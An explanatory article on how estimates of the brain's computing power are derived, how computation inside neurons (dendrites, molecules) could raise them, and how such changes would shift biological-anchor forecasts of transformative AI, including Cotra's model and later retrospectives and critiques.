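# How much computation inside neurons matters for brain-based AI forecasts

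## How the brain's computation is estimated, and what the usual estimate leaves out

An estimate of the brain's computing power is the number of arithmetic operations per second a digital computer would need to do what a human brain does. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have used such estimates since the 1980s, because the brain is a working example of human-level intelligence and scientists can count its parts. Most estimators count the signals between brain cells and allow little for what happens inside each cell. Electrical effects in the cell's branches, chemical reactions and, according to some proposals, quantum processes might also perform computation. If they do, the estimate rises, and forecasts based on it move later.

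In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, with 10^15 near the middle. Below, "the baseline estimate" refers to this range. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published it.

### Neurons and the signals between them

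The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, which estimators round to 10^11, and roughly as many other cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive input from other neurons, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries output away. The far end of the axon splits into many terminals. Each terminal meets another cell, usually on a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse, where a gap of about 20 nanometres separates the two cells.

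Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell, which holds the interior at about −70 millivolts. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it reaches about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps. This brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to its terminals, where it can trigger the release of chemicals. These cross the gap to the next cell, bind to its receptors and shift its voltage. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size and direction of that shift in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and many neuroscientists treat those changes as the core of learning.

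One spike arriving at one synapse is a synaptic event. It is the unit that most brain estimates count.

### Why forecasters wanted a number

Computing power is usually measured in floating point operations per second, or FLOP/s. One floating point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers. In 2020 a V100, a graphics chip used for AI, cost about $10,000 and could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4×10^17 FLOP/s.

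FLOP/s measures only the speed of arithmetic, so it leaves out other limits such as memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain-sized simulation, storing the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory, which he didn't have, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith sets such problems aside by assuming adequate memory and connections. He estimates how much floating point arithmetic would be enough to get the same results as neurons, without assuming that neurons do anything resembling it.

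The roboticist Hans Moravec based one of the classic estimates on the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that detecting an edge or a movement takes 100 calculations, and that there are ten detections a second for each of the million fibres in the optic nerve. That gives 10^9 calculations per second for the retina, which he scaled up to 10^14 for the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections between neurons and got about 10^16 calculations per second. Both men then used the rate at which computers were improving to estimate when hardware would reach those speeds.

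Both of them recognised the obvious objection that hardware does nothing without software. The objection is more exact in machine learning, where training produces the software and takes far more computation than running the finished system. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. But training a system consists largely of running it over and over, so the computation needed to run it still affects how much is needed to train it. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted an estimate of the brain's computation, which its analyst Ajeya Cotra was using as an input to a forecasting model she was building.

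### Deriving the baseline estimate

The core of the calculation is a product of three quantities:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per synaptic event

The number of synapses is uncertain. Most counts fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all.

Many earlier estimators assumed a spike rate of about 100 per second. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Choosing every parameter to lower the estimated energy use of spikes raised this only to 0.94, and an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of neurons in the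 cat's visual cortex are nearly silent. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the top of the range would rise by a factor of ten.

Multiplying the first two quantities gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. What does each one cost? At the low end, a single FLOP: when a spike arrives, add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. A spike either comes or does not come, so there is nothing to multiply, and eight bits of precision are probably plenty, given that one study put the information held at a synapse at a minimum of 4.7 bits. At the high end Carlsmith allows 100 FLOP. This covers an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who budgets 40 FLOP for the way the current at a synapse rises and decays after a spike, and it leaves a cushion for things not yet understood. The extremes are then:

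- low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith budgets the same amount of computation for learning. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and the standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Carlsmith does not add this budget to the first, because a factor of two or three matters little in a range this wide.

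A separate estimate covers firing decisions, in which a neuron either spikes or doesn't in response to all its inputs. The computation required depends on which mathematical model of the neuron is good enough and how often a computer must update it.

| Neuron model | Arithmetic | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cut-off function, as in artificial networks | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
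| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOP every 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks currents through ion channels | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

Carlsmith's estimate assigns neurons as much computation as synapses, even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons, because it counts the two at different rates. He counts a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, but counts a neuron's at every time step, a hundred to ten thousand times a second. Counting even one FLOP per synapse every millisecond would put the total at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, and he lists this among the ways his range could be too low. In the other direction, a program might save up a neuron's inputs and work out its spikes in batches, which would reduce the computation needed for firing decisions.

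All three models in the table are point neurons, which sum the inputs at a single point and ignore the shape of the cell. An input at the tip of a dendrite therefore counts the same as one beside the cell body. Even the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes ion channels in detail, has only one voltage for the whole cell. The high end of the estimate is large enough to cover some simple models of dendrites, but not the very large networks that some researchers have needed to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, or molecular processes that must run at every moment inside every cell. The estimate also leaves out quantum effects, because Carlsmith considers only non-quantum computers.

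He also considered signals outside the standard account, including slowly diffusing chemicals, non-neuronal cells and direct electrical connections. He judged that none would add much, because each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant than ordinary spiking.

He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. These are personal degrees of belief, and he warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. His range agrees with older ones, but that is also weak support, because the older estimates built on synaptic events would all be wrong if counting synaptic events is the wrong approach. Those estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because they use different guesses about synapse counts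 and spike rates. The few estimators who tried to include dendrites, proteins or structures inside the cell got 10^19 to 10^21.

### How the answer grows with detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how much computation it would take to include the detail that the baseline omits. It considers scanning a particular brain and running a software copy of it, which is a more demanding project than AI. It lists eleven levels of detail and, for eight of them, estimates the number of things to track, the arithmetic for each and the number of updates per second.

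| What the model tracks | Things to track | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Factor above 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of neuron populations | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^3 |
| Voltages and currents in small compartments of each cell | 10^16 variables | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^7 |
| The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^10 |
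| The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^11 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^12 |
| Where the complexes sit in the cell | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^15 |
| Individual molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^28 |

The figures are rough, as Sandberg and Bostrom stress. The second row does not match its own inputs, since 10^15 connections at 10 FLOP each, updated a thousand times a second, make 10^19 FLOP per second. The jumps between rows are still informative. The first big jump, from 10^18 to 10^22, comes where the model starts dividing each neuron into compartments instead of treating it as a unit. The last and largest jump comes mainly from how often the model must update, because a model of single molecules needs 10^15 updates for each second of brain activity.

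These gaps shift forecasts by decades. Sandberg and Bostrom extended the supercomputer trends of 2008 and estimated that $1 million would buy enough computing power to simulate the brain at the level of spiking neurons by 2019, cell compartments by 2033 and individual molecules by 2111. Using the slower trend in ordinary computers, they estimated 2068 for cell compartments.

The level of detail a brain copy needs depends on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour can be predicted without the fine details of the small scale. Digital computers have this property, since someone who knows the logic operations can ignore the electric currents that carry them out. In a turbulent fluid, however, anyone who wants to predict the large swirls has to compute the small ones as well. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants thought that a brain copy would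 need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and small-molecule concentrations, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two thought it might have to include proteins, at least at first. The poll was informal and most participants already had an interest in brain copying, so it is better evidence of how open the question was than of the answer.

### Simulation cost and task cost

The large numbers in that table are estimates of the FLOP/s needed to simulate a physical process in detail. An AI forecast needs the FLOP/s sufficient to perform the tasks the brain performs, by whatever method. These two amounts can differ greatly. When a person multiplies two long numbers in their head, for example, an enormous number of neurons take part, and simulating them in detail would take far more computation than the multiplication itself, which takes one FLOP.

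Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a chip whose workings engineers know completely. It has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick, much as people estimating the brain's computation count one per synaptic event. The total would be 2×10^19 operations per second, about 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Something similar happened when hobbyists simulated the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, transistor by transistor. A computer running at about 1 gigahertz could run the simulated chip at only 1 kilohertz, a million times slower.

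Counting parts can therefore greatly overestimate the computation required, and this applies to the baseline estimate as well as the higher ones. Groups of neurons often behave redundantly. In one analysis, about ten variables captured most of the activity of local networks containing thousands of cells. If whole groups of neurons are the right unit, even 10^13 FLOP/s could be more than the brain's tasks require. The chip example does not prove that brains work this way, though, because engineers designed transistors so that their inner physics would not matter to the computation, and nobody designed neurons with that aim. A modeller who picks too coarse a level may also underestimate the computation required and build a model that cannot do the brain's tasks.

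Brain-based estimates aim for an amount of computation that is sufficient, but not necessarily the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying an old steel bridge. A builder who works out how many bricks could replace the steel might learn that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a cleverer design would need half as many.

### What inside a cell can matter

The main general argument for expecting the inside of a neuron to need little computation comes from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, according to Carlsmith. The argument is that a brain produces behaviour through cells that signal to one another, so a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends out. A model that receives the same signals as the cell and sends the same ones in reply can therefore replace the cell, whatever it leaves out of the interior.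 If every cell that matters is replaced this way, the result performs the brain's tasks.

A computer doesn't need to imitate most of what a cell does, such as repairing its membrane or burning sugar, because these processes affect the cell's signals only by keeping it alive. A long list of molecules is therefore not evidence that a neuron's task requires a lot of computation.

Limits on the information entering and leaving a neuron do not establish that it does little computation internally, because a short input and a short output can have a great deal of computation between them. Factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, into its two primes took roughly 900 years of processor time. A neuron receives roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits every second, so limits on its input alone cannot rule out a large amount of processing. Neurons presumably do not factor large numbers, but concluding that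 they do little internal computation requires evidence about what they actually compute.

A chemical change that doesn't affect a cell's output today may alter its response next week. If the cell stores a memory this way, the model has to include the change, because learning is one of the tasks that brains perform. Slow changes usually take little computation because they happen rarely, but a program may still have to update the chemistry behind them very often.

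### The burden of proof

Experiments could in principle settle how much of a neuron's interior matters, but neuroscientists cannot record all the inputs to a neuron in a living animal or stimulate them at will, and they do not know what task most circuits perform. Better tools might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, the chip mentioned above, with perfect access to every part. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

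Because there is so little direct evidence, an expert's estimate depends heavily on their starting assumptions. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, starts with simple models that have had some success and wants strong reasons before adding anything to them. He grants that protein circuits inside cells could in theory carry out complex computations that the brain relies on. Research on the retina gives his approach some support. In a 2016 talk, he described a simple model whose predictions of retinal responses to a natural film had an 80% correlation with the real responses. When the film was shown repeatedly, the real responses had a correlation of only 85 to 90% with each other.

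Stephen Larson starts from the opposite position. He works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, and thinks the worst-case estimate should be the default as long as nobody knows how far neurons can be simplified. He suspects that the successes of simple models are a biased sample, because researchers report the cases where such models work. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 no model captured even half of its behaviour. Carlsmith notes, however, that a shortage of computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle. The lack of a good model shows how little biologists know about neurons, but it doesn't show that imitating them takes a lot of computation.

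Larson's default is reasonable for someone trying to copy a nervous system, because keeping a useless detail does little harm, while dropping one that matters could make the copy fail. A forecaster has to assign probabilities to what the science will eventually show, and Carlsmith argues that being unable to rule out a mechanism that requires a lot of computation is no reason to make it the best guess. Meister's default is better for forecasting, but it too deserves less confidence wherever the simple models are untested, which includes most of the cortex.

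## How a brain estimate becomes a forecast date

A higher brain estimate delays a forecast by an amount that depends on how much more computation it implies for training an AI system, and on how fast that computation is becoming affordable. The best-known model that quantifies both is the one Ajeya Cotra was building at Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), by which she means a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

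Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She then projected how much training compute the best-funded developer could afford in each later year. The forecast date is the first year in which that developer could afford more than the estimated requirement. In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody knew how much more TAI would take, so Cotra looked for quantities in biology that might be close to the answer. She chose six of these "anchors", gave each a probability, and reserved 10% for the possibility that even the largest was too small.

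Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarises the result as a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

### The six anchors

The last column gives the effect on required training compute if the brain performs ten times as many FLOP/s as Cotra thought.

| Anchor | Probability | Median training compute (FLOP) | Where brain FLOP/s enters | Effect of a tenfold higher brain estimate |
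|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | Multiplied by the seconds in 32 years | about 10 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | Size of the model and amount of data | about 63 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3×10^33 | Size of the model only | 10 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3×10^34 | Size of the model and amount of data | about 63 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | Size of the model and amount of data | about 63 times |
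| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | Only through the neurons of tiny animals | between none and 10 times |
| None of these | 10% | more than the evolution anchor | – | – |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It starts from the computation a brain performs while growing up, which is 10^24 FLOP for a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, to 10^27 FLOP, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on roughly 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She then ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP, since developers had already trained systems with that much computation and none had been transformative. She also partly discounted values up to 10^27 FLOP, and together these changes moved the median to about 10^28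 FLOP.

Because the anchor is a product, ten times the brain FLOP/s means ten times the training compute. About 30% of the anchor's probability lay at levels of compute that Cotra discounted because companies could already afford them, which was one of her reasons for giving the anchor a weight of only 5%. A higher brain estimate would leave less of the distribution in that range, so the median would rise by slightly less than a factor of ten and the anchor would become a little more believable.

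The evolution anchor barely involves the human brain. Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation going on in all animals at a typical moment. She estimated that computation from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. She assumed 10^21 of them, each performing about 10^4 FLOP/s, for a total of 10^25 FLOP/s. She based the figure for a single worm on the roughly 7,500 synapses of *C. elegans*. Extra computation inside neurons would raise this anchor in proportion if it happens in every neuron, including a worm's, but would barely change it if it happens only in the large, heavily branched neurons of mammals. Cotra also mentions that for the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She didn't correct for this, or for the many ways engineers could be more efficient than natural selection.

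For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed a model that takes as much computation to run as those in the neural-network anchors but has only 7.5×10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. (A parameter is a number that training adjusts, much as learning adjusts a synaptic weight.) The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, rather than among the brains themselves. A higher brain estimate raises the computation needed to run this model but not its number of parameters, so training compute rises in proportion to the estimate.

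Cotra doubted that researchers could copy this trick soon. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's, so by the same logic about $2 million should have paid for a mouse-sized model that could learn complex new games within an hour or so of play, but no such model existed in 2020.

### Why training compute can rise faster than the brain estimate

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the probability, and the median of the whole forecast falls within the medium-horizon one. Cotra started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10^16 for the model, on the view that the designs of 2020 were probably somewhat less efficient than brains. She then used this formula:

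training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^0.8

Here *F* is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much information as a person does in one second. A language model takes in three or four words in that time. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^0.8 is the number of data points needed to train them. Cotra based the exponent of about 0.8 on theory and on experiments measuring how data requirements grow with model size.

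*H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that has to learn how to master new skills over months. Cotra's medians are 32 seconds for the short horizon, about nine hours for the medium and one year for the long. For the medium horizon, 10^16 FLOP per second times 3×10^4 seconds is 3×10^20 FLOP per data point, so her median of 3×10^34 FLOP implies about 10^14 data points.

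The horizon was her largest uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible, a range of nine orders of magnitude.

Brain FLOP/s enters the formula twice. It sets *F* directly, and it sets *P* because Cotra assumed that the number of parameters grows in proportion to the model's FLOP/s. Networks of the time performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and she guessed that a model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. From this she settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing 10^16 FLOP/s by 30 gives 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Under the proportionality assumption, training compute grows as *F* × *F*^0.8, or *F*^1.8, so ten times the brain FLOP/s means about 63 times (10^1.8) the training compute. Cotra rounds this up to about two orders of magnitude.

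The assumption of a fixed ratio matters a great deal for processes inside neurons. Suppose that dendrites process their inputs in a complex way, but follow the same rule in every cell. A program that imitated them would do more arithmetic per synapse but have no more synaptic weights to learn, so its parameter count would stay the same and training compute would rise only in proportion to the arithmetic, as with the genome anchor. Now suppose that neurons store memories in molecules as well as in synapses. Those memories are extra quantities to learn, so the parameter count rises and the exponent of 1.8 is more appropriate. A multiplier of 1,000 adds three orders of magnitude to training compute in the dendrite case and 5.4 in the molecule case. Cotra had no reason to separate the two cases, because she worked from a single number for the whole brain.

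### Years of delay for each factor of ten

The other half of the calculation is the growth in what developers can afford. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* distinguishes physical FLOP, which is spending multiplied by the FLOP a dollar buys, from effective FLOP, which also counts improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for some result, the same hardware delivers twice the effective FLOP. The delay is then a simple division:

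years of delay = orders of magnitude added to training compute ÷ orders of magnitude of effective compute gained per year

According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. These trends correspond to yearly factors of 1.32, 1.41 and 1.26 to 1.41. Their product is the yearly growth in effective compute, a factor of 2.4 to 2.6, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude.

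The real rate has been much higher. Scott Alexander's February 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives figures based on Epoch's data. Physical compute for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, and algorithms have improved by a factor of 3.0 a year. Together these make a factor of 10.7 a year, slightly more than one order of magnitude.

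| Multiplier on the brain estimate | Delay at 2020 rates, if data grows too | Delay at measured rates, if data grows too | Delay at 2020 rates, same data | Delay at measured rates, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 to 5 years | 1.7 years | 2.4 to 2.7 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 13 to 15 years | 5 years | 7 to 8 years | 3 years |
| 10^6 | 26 to 29 years | 10 to 11 years | 14 to 16 years | 6 years |

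A rough check suggests that Cotra's rates are the right ones to use. The medium-horizon median of 3×10^34 FLOP is 11.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^23 FLOP of 2020. At her rates, closing that gap takes 27 to 31 years and ends between 2047 and 2051, close to her full model's median of 2052. At the measured rates, it takes 11 years and ends in 2031. If the data requirement grows too, that 2031 date would move to about 2033 with a multiplier of 10, 2036 with 1,000, and 2042 with a million.

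Faster growth reduces how far an error in the anchors shifts the forecast date, whatever the error's source. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is a difference of 17 to 19 years at Cotra's growth rates and seven years at the measured rates.

### Growth will not stay this fast

All the delays in the table assume constant growth, which is reasonable for one or two orders of magnitude but not for ten. In her own forecast, Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, assumed the price of computation would level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, and capped algorithmic progress at a level that depended on the anchor.

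With a multiplier of a million, the medium-horizon requirement would be about 2×10^45 FLOP, or 20,000 times her evolution anchor. She assumed that TAI would not arrive this century in the 10% of cases where the requirement exceeds that anchor. A multiplier that large would therefore move most of the probability she gives to the neural-network anchors past 2100, which is a bigger change than adding 26 years to her forecast.

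Physical limits may arrive much sooner than that. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, limited first by electric power and then by chip manufacturing. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress that took about six years would take 20 to 25. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* also simulates a slowdown, in which the fast growth of recent years gives way at some uncertain date to the historical pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to double their transistor count about every two years.

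If physical compute slows by that much while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute grows by about 0.64 orders of magnitude a year. The largest multiplier, a million, then delays the forecast by 16 to 18 years, instead of the 10 to 11 in the table. Algorithmic progress might slow as well, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If it slows by the same proportion, the delay is 31 to 42 years, which is longer than under the 2020 assumptions.

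Multiplying the brain estimate by ten delays the forecast date by a couple of years if developers can add the extra computation before growth in computing slows. Multiplying it by a million delays the date by decades on most assumptions, because developers would have to add nearly all of the extra computation after the slowdown.

### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

By early 2026, a median in the 2050s looked far too late. Alexander puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In his retrospective, Alexander attributes the error mainly to the input for algorithmic progress.

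He relies on a comparison that John Crox published in 2025. Crox graded Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and arrived at a median of 2043. Cotra and Davidson had both come close on spending and the price of computation, but they had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the measured figure was 200%. They had also made a smaller error by leaving out the trend towards longer training runs. With Epoch's rates instead, Davidson's model gives 2030.

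Cotra's figure came mostly from one study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards TAI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. According to Alexander, later work found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

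Alexander's diagnosis fits the years up to 2025 better than the years after. He gives the old assumption as growth of 3.6 times a year in effective compute, well above the 2.4 to 2.6 implied by Cotra's long-run inputs, probably because she expected spending to rise very quickly until 2025 and more slowly after that. For the later period, she assumed physical compute would grow about 1.9 times a year, which falls short of the measured 3.6 by nearly as much as her algorithmic assumption falls short of 3.0. If investment continues at its recent pace for some years, she will have underestimated growth in both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

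Critics of the retrospective replied that the real error was the anchor. They argue that the amount of computation AI needs is harder to estimate than the growth rates, and that Cotra based her estimate of it on irrelevant quantities, such as the computation performed by nematodes. Alexander responds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. The critics answer that a method that produces absurd estimates at both extremes gives no reason to trust the estimate in the middle.

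The forecast date cannot settle this dispute, because fast growth towards a high requirement and slow growth towards a low one can end in the same year. At Cotra's growth rates, compute grows by about four orders of magnitude in ten years, so a forecaster who kept her rates and cut the requirement to 10^27 FLOP would also have predicted 2030. Epoch AI has since measured the growth, which leaves the requirement as the open question. Epoch's *Direct approach* argues that such models are hard to test, because they predict only the arrival of human-level AI and nothing before it, and because Cotra's six anchors together cover more than 20 orders of magnitude.

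AI progress is already testing part of the model. At the measured rates, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP in about 2025, and it would reach the short-horizon anchor's 10^31 in about 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor's 3×10^34 in about 2031. If TAI arrives well before 2031, the medium-horizon requirement was too high even with a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, and a higher brain estimate would make the model fit worse. This would mean that AI did not need to match the computation inside neurons, which could still be large.

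### Does the brain constrain AI at all?

Some critics reject the whole approach. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky does so in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he argues with past and present forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use electricity in very different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know so little about how either one turns computation into intelligence.

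On his account, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the amount of available hardware is easy to graph. Biology provides a single data point on how much hardware is needed, and it comes from a process very unlike engineering.

He is also confident that a skilled designer could match the brain with less computation than it uses. Few neurons fire more than 200 times a second, and a rule of thumb in neuroscience is that a moment of perception takes at most 100 successive steps. The brain makes up for this slowness by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one, while the reverse is often impossible. A chip might therefore need few operations for some tasks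 that take a brain a huge number.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, one character also suggests that general intelligence might require simulating the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter. Yudkowsky grants that copying a particular person could take such detail, but finds it wildly implausible that every one of those molecular flows does useful work that no simpler design could do. He is much more open to the possibility that changes in protein production inside neurons, which help make the strengthening of a synapse last, are important and require a lot of computation. He doesn't call this likely, but he thinks science does produce surprises of this kind. An imaginary Hans Moravec replies that such changes are slow and local, so they probably require little computation compared with the spikes.

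In Yudkowsky's view, the baseline estimate could be badly wrong about the brain, and correcting it would still do little to help predict AI. If he is right, multiplying the estimate by a million should barely change a sensible forecast.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the model in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* and in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He values it as a soft upper limit on AI timelines. Training an enormous network by brute force is one way to get TAI, and by the time somebody can afford to do that, somebody will probably have built TAI either that way or by a cheaper route. The argument does not depend on AI resembling a brain, or even on the final system using today's methods. Cotra read the model similarly, but treated her median as a rough central estimate because obstacles other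 than computation could also cause delays.

A limit of this kind holds only if the brute-force route works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky's view has held up better on this point. Alexander finds that the scaling trends have mostly held and that progress since 2020 has largely come from more computation, as Cotra expected. Some of Alexander's critics say that the sort of new method Yudkowsky had in mind did arrive around 2024, when developers began having models use much more computation to work out each answer. Alexander considers that change too small to qualify.

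Yudkowsky did better on the direction of the error. He argued that because knowledge accumulates, an estimate based on the best current method will nearly always be too high. He also tested Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress against the past. That rate implied that researchers with the techniques of 2006 and about 50 times the computing power could have reproduced any AI result of 2021, which he found absurd. Alexander blamed the same assumed rate more than four years later.

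The success of scaling shows that computation drives progress in AI, but not that AI becomes transformative at the brain's FLOP/s. Karnofsky's defence doesn't depend on that second claim. But if the anchor is an upper limit, a higher brain estimate mainly makes the limit less informative. If a multiplier of 1,000 delays the brute-force route by five years, developers could still find a route that needs less computation in the meantime. The more likely that is, the less the five-year delay moves the expected date.

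## What dendrites do, and the argument that they add little

In a point-neuron model, a dendrite is a wire that delivers every input to the cell body at full strength. Real dendrites weaken some signals, amplify others and can produce electrical spikes of their own. Neuroscientists call this dendritic computation, and Carlsmith thinks it is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires.

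### How inputs combine on a branch

A dendrite with no active channels behaves like a leaky cable. Charge that enters at a synapse spreads along the branch, and some of it escapes through the membrane on the way. For a steady signal in a long, uniform branch, the voltage falls exponentially with distance:

V(x) = V₀ × e^(−x/λ)

V₀ is the voltage change at the synapse, x is the distance from it, and λ is the distance over which the signal falls to 37% of its size. With typical membrane properties, λ is about 600 micrometres for a branch one micrometre thick, and half that for a branch a quarter as thick. Brief signals fade faster, because they end before the membrane has fully charged, and they lose more wherever a thin branch joins a thick one. A brief input at the far tips of a large cortical neuron can shrink by a factor of several dozen before it reaches the cell body.

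Neighbouring inputs interact even in a passive branch. An excitatory synapse opens channels, and the current through them depends on how far the local voltage still has to rise, so one input leaves less current for the next. A formula in Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, captures this. For a branch at the end of the tree it is:

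u = E / (1 + E + I)

E and I are the strengths of excitation and inhibition relative to the membrane's leak, and u is the voltage on a scale from 0 (rest) to 1 (the level towards which excitation pulls). If that scale spans 70 millivolts, one input of strength 0.2 raises the voltage by about 12 millivolts, and two raise it by 20, where simple addition would give 23. If inhibition of strength 1 arrives at the same time, the two inputs raise it by only 12. Inhibition of this kind, called shunting, mostly divides the response instead of subtracting from it.

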